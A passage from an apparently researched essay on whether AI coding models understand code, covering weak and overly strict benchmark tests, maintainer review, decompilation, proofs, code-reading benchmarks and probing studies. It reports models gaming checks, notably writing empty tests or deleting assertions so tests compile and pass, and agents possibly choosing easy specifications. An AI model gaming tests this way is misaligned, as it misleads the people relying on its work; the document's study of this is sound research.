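Those models are long out of date, but researchers have since found the same weakness in SWE-bench Verified. Its tests come from the projects themselves, whose developers wrote them to check one particular fix, so they don't reliably separate correct fixes from wrong ones. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The human fix converted the password to text in case it was a number. The original test used only the password "secret", so 25 fixes that left out the conversion passed.

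*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found this example by strengthening the benchmark's tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests that ran the lines of code related to each fix. It then wrote deliberately wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, along with new tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place.

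Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected fixes by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. They also tried the method on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and scores fell by a similar amount, so harder tasks evidently don't guarantee better tests.

On 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the new tests wrongly required details specific to the human fix, and Yu and colleagues had to correct or remove those requirements. Even without any of the new tests for those 53 tasks, the remaining new tests still reject about 15% of the fixes.

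### Tests that reject correct programs

The Django request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so the stronger test is arguably unfair. When a test requires more than the task specified, *SWE-bench* scores can be too low rather than too high. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a panel of AI judges that looked for such tests and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro.

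A language model then loosened the flagged tests. Of the existing fixes that had failed only the benchmark's own tests for the task, 61% now passed. Some of these may still have been wrong, because a loosened test can accept faulty programs. For comparison, the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of such fixes passed. The difference suggests that many of the flagged tests were too strict.

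People who audited the benchmarks reached similar conclusions. OpenAI examined 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing tasks that models often failed, and found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the whole benchmark). A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and some because they are too weak. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so for 4.1%.

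The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. On some of these, an incomplete fix may have passed weak tests. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task left out, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. The share of tasks a model can do may therefore be higher or lower than its benchmark score.

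### Satisfying the checker instead of the task

Yu and colleagues suspect that agents write shallow fixes because developers reward models for passing tests, but their results don't establish this. The agents couldn't have tailored their fixes to the benchmark's tests because they couldn't see them, and a programmer who overlooked a case would have made the same mistakes.

*LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Four models from 2025 wrote tests for one part of SAP HANA, a commercial database whose code isn't public. When a test didn't compile, the model received the error message and could try again, up to ten times. This raised the share of tests that compiled two- to threefold, and to as much as 99% for GPT-5. But the models often got a test to compile by deleting what it was supposed to check or by leaving it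 empty, and an empty test always passes.

To find out whether the tests were useful, the researchers planted small faults in the database code and measured the share that the tests caught, called the mutation score. For example, suppose `int best = 0` in the `largest` function were changed to `int best = 1`. The two tests with the lists 3, 9, 4 and 7, 1 would still pass, so they would miss the fault even though they run the faulty line.

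GPT-5's tests, written from the source code alone, ran 46% of the database component's lines but caught only 10% of the planted faults. When GPT-5 also had files showing how the code fitted together, its tests ran 61% of the lines and caught 25% of the faults. A reduced set of human-written tests did better, running 67% of the lines and catching 30% of the faults, but still missed most of them. The experiment covered a single component, and the researchers repeated each condition only twice.

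The models may have been able to write better tests. Their only feedback came from the compiler, and an empty test is the easiest kind to compile. Bekmyradov and colleagues propose telling the models which planted faults their tests missed. If the models' new tests then caught more of them, the weakness of the original tests would have been largely due to the limited feedback.

### What maintainers would accept

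The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes it accepts, and they consider more than whether a change passes tests. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

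The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had previously accepted, and this time approved only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the best score a model could expect and scaled the models' scores accordingly, so a model whose changes maintainers would accept on 34% of tasks would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when tests did.

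Some of the rejected changes were only poorly styled or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem. The adjustment may make the models look slightly worse than they are, since maintainers might have recognised some of the old human fixes and approved them more readily. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable changes. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

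*SWE-Gate* (2026) still found a similar gap when it added a second set of tests for constraints that matter in code review. Four models produced 644 changes that passed the ordinary tests, but 221 of these, about a third, failed the additional ones. GPT-5.5 did only a little better than average, with 67 failures among 227 changes.

METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the benchmark's tests. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one of 27 tasks. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests are too strict, but OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, and a change can solve the problem without being good enough for a maintainer to accept.

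### Matching a program byte for byte

Some programmers use a check that doesn't depend on choosing test inputs. In matching decompilation, they start with the machine code of an old video game and write C code that compiles to the same bytes. If the bytes of a function match, it will behave like the original on every input. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* is an example of this work with an agent. According to its title, Claude Code was used on 51% of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game.

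Identical bytes still don't make the source code good. *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* explains that it should also look like something a programmer of the time might plausibly have written. Here are two functions that read a temperature from the weather service's data:

```c
int get_tenths(struct reading *r) { return r->tenths; }
int get_second(int *p) { return p[1]; }
```

A compiler will normally produce the same instructions whether the code refers to `tenths` by name or by its position, because `tenths` is the second whole number in the struct. Only the name tells a reader what the number means. Someone who added a field at the beginning of the struct would also have to find and correct every line that uses the position. The Nintendo 64 post makes a related point in favour of plausible code, that later functions can share its helpers and data structures.

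Matching decompilation is also an unusually well-specified task. The original machine code determines every detail of what the new code must do, and a program can measure how close each attempt comes. An agent that succeeds has shown it can work back from machine code to C, which is a substantial skill. But it hasn't had to decide what the game should do, and a perfect match reproduces any bugs in the original.

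### Proofs and their specifications

A proof of correctness also covers every possible input, and it works for new programs as well as copies. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, whether a model found the proof by insight or by trying thousands of alternatives.

The specification can still have gaps, like the one that let a sorting function always return the list 1, 2. Suppose somebody specifies `largest` like this:

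- For every i from 0 to n − 1, the result is at least a[i].

This sounds sensible, but the faulty function satisfies it on every list. For −5 and −2, for example, it returns 0, which is larger than both. To rule that function out, the specification needs a second condition:

- For some i from 0 to n − 1, the result equals a[i].

Now the faulty function can't be proved correct. The second condition also shows that the request didn't cover empty lists, which have no entry for the result to equal. Somebody has to decide whether the function should report an error when given an empty list or whether its callers must never pass one.

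When agents moved a C compiler and its existing proof into Lean in 2026, people had already worked out what to prove. An agent that writes both the program and the specification could choose a specification that is easy to meet, much as the models in Bekmyradov and colleagues' experiment wrote tests that were easy to compile. A person would then have to read the specification carefully, which is usually less work than reading the whole program but requires knowing what the program is for.

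### Changing the program later

A program can pass all these checks and still be difficult to change. Naur expected this to happen whenever the people who understood a program had left. He argued that a new team can't recover that understanding from the program's text alone and may do better to solve the problem afresh.

Coding agents are an extreme case. Carlini's agents began each session with only the information in the files. In Cursor's final design, each agent that writes code is given only its own task and doesn't communicate with the others. By Naur's standard, the team breaks up at the end of every session. If he was right, programs written this way should become steadily harder to extend.

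Some evidence fits this prediction, including the features that Carlini's agents kept breaking. Lin also reports that the first version of Cursor's browser ended up with an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, although he blames the original instructions. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a programmer who works mostly in Python finds that agents commonly write two to three times more code than necessary. That is one person's experience, but extra code makes later changes harder, since whoever makes them has more to read and more places to keep consistent.

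METR's study is also a test of Naur's view, because maintainers are the people most likely to have what he called the theory of their project. They rejected many of the models' changes that passed the tests, much as the original team in Naur's compiler example objected to the newcomers' additions. But a rejection for poor style doesn't show that a model misunderstood the program, and the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes.

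Other results are hard to reconcile with Naur's claim that nobody can revive a program from its text. Codex repaired the C compiler for Regehr, although another company's model had written it. In a later run of the browser project, Cursor's agents badly broke the code by splitting it into many separate parts, but Lin reports that they had it close to working again within a few days. This is weaker evidence than Regehr's, because Cursor sells coding agents and published no measurements of how well the new structure held up.

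A defender of the models can reply that Naur underestimated how much a reader can recover from code and documentation. In 1985, a new programmer might have needed months to read a large program. A model can search all of it in minutes and reread the relevant files before each change. Agents can also leave explanations for later agents. When Cursor's agents finish a task, they send the agent that assigned it a report of their findings, concerns and any departures from the plan.

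Naur would answer that the reasons for a design are often missing from both the code and the notes. The weather service stores temperatures as whole tenths of a degree. Suppose its programmers chose this because computers add whole numbers exactly but often introduce small rounding errors with decimal fractions. A user now asks for readings in hundredths. An agent that doesn't know the reason might switch to ordinary decimal numbers, which would pass most tests. The original programmers would store whole hundredths instead.

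To test whether agents recover reasons like this, researchers could give many new agents the same program and ask for the change to hundredths, giving half of them a note that explains the original choice. If the agents without the note kept whole numbers just as often as the others, they would have worked out what they needed from the code. If they kept them much less often, Naur would be right that the text had left out something important, though a short note would have been enough to supply it.

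## Do models that write working code also understand code they read?

Programmers have to read a program before they can change it. People who write good programs can usually also say what a short program prints, spot its faults and explain how it works. Employers and examiners rely on this when they judge an author by a few programs and assume skills they haven't tested. If a model writes good code but fails at these reading tasks, its programs are weaker evidence of understanding than the same programs from a person would be.

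Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why a few correct answers can show that a person understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in similar ways. Otherwise the model could pass the exam and still fail questions that no examiner would think to ask someone who had passed.

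### A scale for understanding an algorithm

"Understanding" is too vague to test directly, so *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025) defines five levels of understanding an algorithm by what someone can do with it. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3, the last remainder before zero.

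1. **Execution:** get the right answer for simple inputs, such as 24 and 15.
2. **Step-by-step evaluation:** show every step for a longer case, such as 462 and 948.
3. **Representation:** write code or clear instructions that work for any input.
4. **Examples and explanation:** find an input with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience. One question asks which number below 55 takes the most steps when paired with 55. (It is 34.)
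5. **Extrapolation:** work out what a change would do. One question asks whether doubling the larger number always means more divisions. It doesn't, since 3 and 2 need two divisions but 6 and 2 need only one.

Predicting what a program prints is at level 1 or 2, writing a working program is at level 3, and finding an input for which a faulty program and a correct one give different outputs is at level 5. Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could pass the first three levels, and they associate deeper learning only with the last two.

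In one study, 23 students and several versions of GPT answered the same kinds of questions. The students did better at working through an algorithm than at coding it, while the models did better at coding. GPT-4 scored close to doctoral students, who still beat it at level 5.

Another of their questions was about the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network by adding one route at a time. The task was to give a network in which the algorithm adds exactly six routes. Six of the nine students who saw the question described six parallel routes, and the other three didn't try. None of the networks the GPT models proposed needed six. The models could write code for the algorithm but couldn't construct a simple case with a known result.

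### A short function and an easy slip

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, gave models a Python function that does the same as this one, and asked what it returns for the string "xxxxaaee":

```python
def trim(word):
    word = word.rstrip("a")
    return word.rstrip("e")
```

`rstrip("a")` removes any a's at the end of a string. The string "xxxxaaee" ends in e, so the first line of the function removes nothing. The second line removes both e's, and the function returns "xxxxaa".

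GPT-4 answered "xxxx". A reader could easily make this mistake by recognising what the function is for without following the order of its steps. The function strips a's and e's from the end, and the string ends in a's and e's, so it seems to remove them all.

The mistake doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked the necessary knowledge. When the researchers asked for an input that would make the function return "xxxxaa", GPT-4 correctly suggested "xxxxaae", which works only because the e keeps the first line from affecting the a's.

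CRUXEval has 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines, chosen so that a good programmer could work each one out in about a minute without taking notes. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output for 63% of them, or 81% when it reasoned step by step first. When given an output instead, it found an input that would produce it for 67%, or 75% with reasoning. The best openly available models got fewer than half right without reasoning.

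Further training can also improve how well a model writes code without clearly improving how well it reads code. WizardCoder 34B was a version of Code Llama 34B trained further on material produced by GPT models. This training raised the model's HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but WizardCoder did not significantly outperform Code Llama on CRUXEval.

### Other gaps in earlier models

A faulty program is harder to read correctly if it looks right. For example, the faulty `largest` function returns 0 for the list −5, −2, but a reader who trusts its name and general shape would expect −2.

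Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, found that models often misjudged whether programs were correct. They collected wrong programs that language models had written and that passed a weak check, mixed them with an equal number of correct programs, and asked models to tell them apart. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, and GPT-4 about 80%, when guessing would give 50%. When asked what a wrong program returned, the models other than GPT-4 frequently gave the answer a correct program would have returned, although the researchers had not shown them the original problem.

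In one case, GPT-3.5 judged a faulty bracket-matching program to be correct. The program only counted opening and closing brackets, so it would accept a closing bracket followed by an opening one. Yet when asked to write the function itself, GPT-3.5 accounted for the fact that the closing bracket must come later. The models weren't much better at judging programs for problems they could easily solve. When told only that a program was wrong, they were usually less likely to repair it than to write a correct one from scratch.

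Researchers found similar gaps outside programming. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. On 10 of them, at least one model beat people at writing an answer but did worse than them at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

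Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether language models can use the concepts they explain. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified between about a quarter and a third of the examples. GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out", and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. It is hard to think of a human misunderstanding that would produce all three answers.

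The studies show that a model can write code better than it reads it, so skill at writing code doesn't guarantee skill at reading it. But all of the models tested are now well out of date, so the studies can't establish how large the gap is today.

### Predicting what code does in 2026

On CRUXEval itself, the gap has almost closed. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr report in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both predicted about 99% of the outputs correctly. The questions and answers had been public for two years, so they also tested 684 of the functions on ten new inputs each. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99% and got every new input right for 97% of the functions, which memorised answers can't explain.

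GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 80% on the new inputs, and it got all ten right for 56% of the functions. Spiess and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood the functions less well than its original score suggests. But if its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all ten right for only about 10% of the functions (0.8^10), so it apparently followed many functions completely and had trouble with the rest.

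The test conditions may have been part of the problem. The prompt told the models to output only the answer, and Spiess and colleagues left each model on its default settings, which may have given GPT-5.2 less opportunity to reason. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 97% on the new inputs, which would be strange if scores depended only on how capable each model was.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more for inputs that make a function crash. When the prompt asked for an output value and didn't mention errors, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. When the prompt mentioned that errors were possible and gave an example, their scores rose to 81% and 98%, so the low scores were mostly due to the models taking the original question literally.

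CRUXEval's functions are tiny, and *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026) objects that tests of this kind use code far simpler than real software. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) goes further, with 400 cases based on 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. The models couldn't run anything. For each case they had to predict the program's output on an input that led to a short run, its output on an input that led to a longer run, and the values of several variables during and after a loop in the longer run. The percentages of correct answers included these:

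| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values during loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

The models were recent in October 2026, though stronger ones have since come out. GPT-5.6 Sol could look poor or very good at reading code, depending on how much it could reason before answering.

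Most people couldn't work out some of the longer runs without a computer. One program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates three variables for each character. For the string 00110 it prints 9, which takes a minute to check by hand. The long run used a string of 1,002 characters, and the correct output was 251502. A person would either spend hours on it or look for a pattern that made the steps unnecessary. The final answer doesn't show which a model did, so a wrong answer may come from an arithmetic slip rather than a misunderstanding of the program.

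The hardest cases used one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. Models had to predict the routine's behaviour without running it. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and no other model or setting got any right.

### Do models and people find the same code hard?

If models found the same programs difficult as people do, exams designed for people would be a better guide to what models understand. One way to test whether they do is to use obfuscated code, which has been made harder to read without changing what it does. For example, somebody could rename `largest` to `x1`, or to something misleading such as `average`. They could also cut the function into numbered pieces and add a loop that jumps between them, which hides the order in which the steps run.

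In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave seven small models 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had tried to read in an earlier study. The students correctly predicted the output of 40% of the original functions and 31% of the most heavily obfuscated ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 64% and 56%. The reasoning models tended to have trouble with the same functions as the students, while the models without reasoning training showed almost no such pattern.

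Misleading names hurt the best of these models more than any other change, lowering its score to 52%. The most experienced students, a small group, did better with misleading names, scoring 56% compared with 40% on the original code. Current models probably depend much less on names. When Spiess and colleagues replaced the names in CRUXEval's functions with unrelated ones from real projects, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by less than one percentage point. GPT-5.2's score fell by 23 points, though it was tested under the same conditions that may have limited its reasoning.

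Other evidence suggests that models have difficulties of their own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) showed models a program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the program would produce that output from that input. The wrong outputs came from running the same program on a different input, so they looked plausible. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B was right 96% of the time, while three other general-purpose models scored about 74%.

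The researchers then tried to predict which cases a model would get wrong from about 300 measurements, such as the program's length and its number of branches. Given one success and one failure, the best predictor based on these measurements correctly identified the failure about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the code itself reached 86%. The models' errors therefore followed patterns that the usual measures of complexity capture poorly.

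Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, seem to disagree. In their tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 predicted the output of 94% of simple functions but only 53% of complex ones. On questions about a function's purpose, the role of a variable or an unusual input, its score fell from 100% on simple functions to 75% on complex ones. Both results can be true, because models may do worse on complex code on average even if complexity predicts individual failures poorly. But the researchers tested only two older models and told them to give no reasoning in the prediction task, so the figures are a poor guide to what models could explain by September 2026, when the study was published.

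### Finding faults

The gap is clearer when a model has to find the bug in a nearly correct program. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 173 cases from programming contests. A model had to judge whether a program had a bug, write a test that exposed it, and fix it.

When the models were told that a program had a fault, 86% of the test inputs they wrote obeyed the rules of the problem, but only 61% of their tests exposed the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 exposed it 80% of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less than 70% of the time. The main difficulty was finding an input that triggered the fault, because once a model had one, it could usually work out the correct output. When the models first had to decide whether a program had a fault, they were right 71% of the time. In just under half the cases, they both judged correctly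 and produced a working test.

Repairing a program was harder for models than writing one from scratch, as Gu, Li and colleagues had found with much weaker models two years earlier. Giving models a test made their repairs worse on average, because when the test didn't expose the fault, they still relied on it and changed the wrong part of the program. These results are the best evidence that the earlier gap persisted into early 2026. But contest problems are demanding, and the results include no human programmers for comparison.

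These results also help to explain why Regehr's repairs of the C compiler went so well. Codex had to find the cause of each fault and fix it, but it didn't have to find the inputs that exposed the fault, which was the hardest step for the models in VIBEPASS. Regehr's random program generator had already found those inputs, and he had cut them down to a few lines before passing them to Codex.

*The Path Not Taken* (2026) describes a related test, DexBench, in which a model must predict both what happens in one run and what change would send the program down a different path. Such questions are closer to the top of Reid and Vempala's scale than output prediction is, and more useful for judging whether a model can maintain a program.

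### Running the code instead of simulating it

A programmer who wants to know what a program prints will normally run it. An agent can do the same, and could answer almost every question about outputs in the October 2026 benchmark this way. So it may not matter much for practical work that a model can't keep track of 1,002 steps without help.

Training experiments also suggest that a model can get much better at simulating short programs without getting better at repairing large ones. Meta's researchers trained a small version of their Code World Model on records of what happens at each step as Python programs run. Its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing real projects, compared with 18.6% for the version trained without these records.

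An agent that can run code still has to choose the inputs, and to find the bug in `largest` it would have to try negative numbers. Poor results at finding faults are therefore stronger evidence that a model doesn't understand code than poor results at long simulations.

People misread code too. Students got 60% of the plain functions wrong in the study that Le and colleagues drew on, and professional programmers missed the bug in binary search for years. It would be unfair to demand that models never make the same mistakes. The strongest evidence against models comes from tests in which the same model writes a program correctly and then gets a simpler question about it wrong, as GPT-3.5 did with the brackets.

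### People who finish tasks without understanding the code

Working code can also give a false impression of what a person understands if a model helped write it. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first on their own and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. With Copilot, their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2, and they finished the first part of the task in half the time. But they scored 48% on questions about the application, compared with 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

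The students always used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, so one might have expected their scores to rise. One student pasted in Copilot's first solution and passed all 13 tests, but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. After writing code, the students who understood the application better went back to inspect it 4.7 times as often as the others. This may have improved their understanding, or better programmers may inspect their code more often anyway.

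Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people knew code they had just produced. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot's help. The researchers then planted faults in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written alone, and took 20% less time. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

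Not every experiment finds that people understand less when they use AI. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 developers in which those who used AI understood about as much as those who didn't. In another they cite, 54 students built a website, and those who used a coding agent knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

A working program used to be good evidence that its author understood it, because there were few ways to produce one without understanding it. A teacher can no longer assume that a student with Copilot understands the working code they hand in. The teacher can still ask the student what the program returns for an unusual input, where it might fail and what removing a line would do.

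## Do models represent inside what a program does?

Besides asking a language model more questions, researchers can record what happens inside it while it writes, and some hold that only this kind of evidence can settle how it produces working code. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she arrives. Her arrival doesn't show whether she used a map, on her phone or in her head, tried every road until she found the school, or just kept turning right, if that happens to lead there from anywhere in town.

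Block, too, had argued that the kind of processing matters as well as the behaviour. Still, if Maha drove straight to hundreds of unfamiliar addresses, she would almost certainly have some sort of map. Behaviour can be strong evidence that an internal map exists, but looking inside may show what is on it and where it has gaps.

### What a probe is

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer then updates. These numbers are the model's internal activity. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a medium-sized open model, each list has 2,048 numbers. They have no labels, so nobody can tell by looking at them whether they record, for example, that a variable is negative.

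A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to find out. They run the model on many programs, save the list of numbers h at a certain point in each, and label it with the fact they are interested in. A linear probe, the simplest kind, learns a weight for each number and a constant b, and estimates

P(the fact is true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If the estimates are good for programs the probe didn't see in training, the model's activity carries information about the fact.

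The standard worry is that the probe computes the answer itself. If the model's activity held only a copy of the program's text, a powerful probe could learn to run the program from that copy and give the right answer, even though the model had never worked it out. Researchers therefore prefer small probes. They also retrain them on random labels, because a probe that can learn those can probably memorise anything. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that even a small probe's success doesn't show that the model's later layers can use the information.

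A probe's failure is hard to interpret too. Yetman describes a model trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes couldn't read from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty. They worked when other researchers trained them to read whether each square held a piece belonging to the player about to move, a piece belonging to the opponent, or no piece.

### Jin and Rinard's experiment

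Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. They kept five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Their programs had no loops or conditions. The experiment went as follows:

1. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each on five random grids.
2. They wrote each example as text, with the five starting grids and five finishing grids followed by the program. The text never showed the grids in between.
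3. They trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict the next token of this text. They then gave it new pairs of grids, and it had to write a program that turned each starting grid into its finishing grid.
4. As it wrote each instruction, they saved its internal activity and ran the unfinished program to find out where the robot actually was.
5. They trained probes to read three facts from the activity: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

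For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and only about 10% were correct. In the next quarter its programs became more varied, and 25% were correct by the end of that quarter. In the last quarter the figure rose to 92.4%. The probes' scores were lowest in the middle period and then rose steadily with the share of correct programs. In a linear fit over the second half of training, the linear probe's score accounted for about 90% of the variation in that share. This correlation alone isn't very strong evidence, since many things improve together during training.

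Jin and Rinard also had to rule out the possibility that the activity recorded only the program's text, which the probes had learned to interpret. Random labels can't test this, because even a probe that could run programs would fail to predict labels unrelated to the program. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the instructions meant. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". It ends up one square to the east, facing east. If left and right swap meanings, it ends up one square to the west, facing west. In a more scrambled version, "turn right" means move forward and "move" means turn left, so the robot ends up one square to the north, facing west.

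They kept the activity they had saved and trained new probes to predict where the robot would have been under the new meanings. If the activity were only a record of the text, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the real ones. These are the scores, which combine the probes' accuracy on the three facts:

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
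| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Network with two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The real meanings were always the easiest to read, so the model's activity contained more than a record of the text. The small drop for swapped turns isn't surprising, because a probe that can read the robot's real position can often work out its mirror image. But the most powerful probe also did fairly well on the scrambled meanings, which suggests that it worked out part of the answer itself instead of reading it all from the activity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model represented part of the robot's situation, but it doesn't show exactly how much.

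Every training program had at least six instructions, so the training text never showed the result of running fewer, and the model couldn't simply have recalled it. After fewer than six instructions, the most powerful probe still read the robot's direction correctly 87% to 89% of the time.

None of this shows that the model used the information to choose its next instruction, because changing the meanings altered what the probes had to predict but did not change the model.

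### Changing the activity to see what it does

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can alter its internal activity as it runs and see whether the output changes to match. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did this with a model of 37.8 million parameters that they had trained on programs like this:

```
b = 8
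q = b
z = q
#z:
```

At the last line, the model has to output the value of `z`, which is 8. The real programs had 17 lines, many irrelevant to the answer, and the model output the correct value for over 99.9% of new ones. Wu and colleagues then ran a second version of each program with a different starting number, such as 3, and copied parts of the model's activity from that run into the original one. When they copied the right parts, the model output 3, although the program in its input still contained an 8. By checking which parts had this effect, they could trace the number from variable to variable.

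Researchers did something similar with the Othello model. According to Yetman, when they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the model's activity, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. In both cases, the model used the information that researchers had found in it.

### Features in larger code models

Results from models that write ordinary code are more mixed. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent the roles that variables play, using a classification from the psychology of programming. In the `largest` function, `best` is a "most-wanted holder" because it keeps the best value so far. In `mean_temp`, `sum` is a "gatherer". Across five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, linear probes distinguished variables that had a given role from similar ones that didn't, with an average precision of 0.90, compared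 with 0.50 for guessing. Giving the variables neutral names hardly lowered the scores.

Vasson and colleagues then tested the probes on programs edited so that a variable lost its role. For example, removing the condition `a[i] > best` would make `best` hold only the latest value. The probes usually gave the edited variable a lower score than the original, but still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. The probes evidently relied partly on the surrounding code looking typical.

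Vasson and colleagues also pushed the models' activity towards particular roles as the models wrote code. In one hand-picked case, a function that had only returned 0 became a working search and passed all three tests. More often, the pushes changed a variable's role and broke the program. Role changes that left the program passing its tests were not clearly more common than with random pushes of the same kind.

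In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model, for signs of whether code is correct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They concluded that one feature reliably predicted wrong programs, with an F1 score of 0.821, while the best feature for correct programs scored only 0.504. F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

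These scores are weak evidence that the model represents either errors or correctness, because both features did about as well as a detector that gives every program the same label. If both features were tested on the same programs, the published figures imply that between 59% and 71% of the programs were wrong. A detector that labeled every program wrong would then have scored between 0.75 and 0.83, and one that labeled every program correct would have scored between 0.45 and 0.58.

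Tahimic and Cheng's interventions had clearer effects. Strengthening a feature associated with correct code fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Removing it broke 83.6% of the correct programs, while removing an unrelated feature broke 19.0%. They rightly concluded that the model needs this feature to write code. But without it, the model often wrote relevant comments and no code, so the feature may have more to do with starting to write code than with getting the code right.

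### Recognising correct programs or easy tasks

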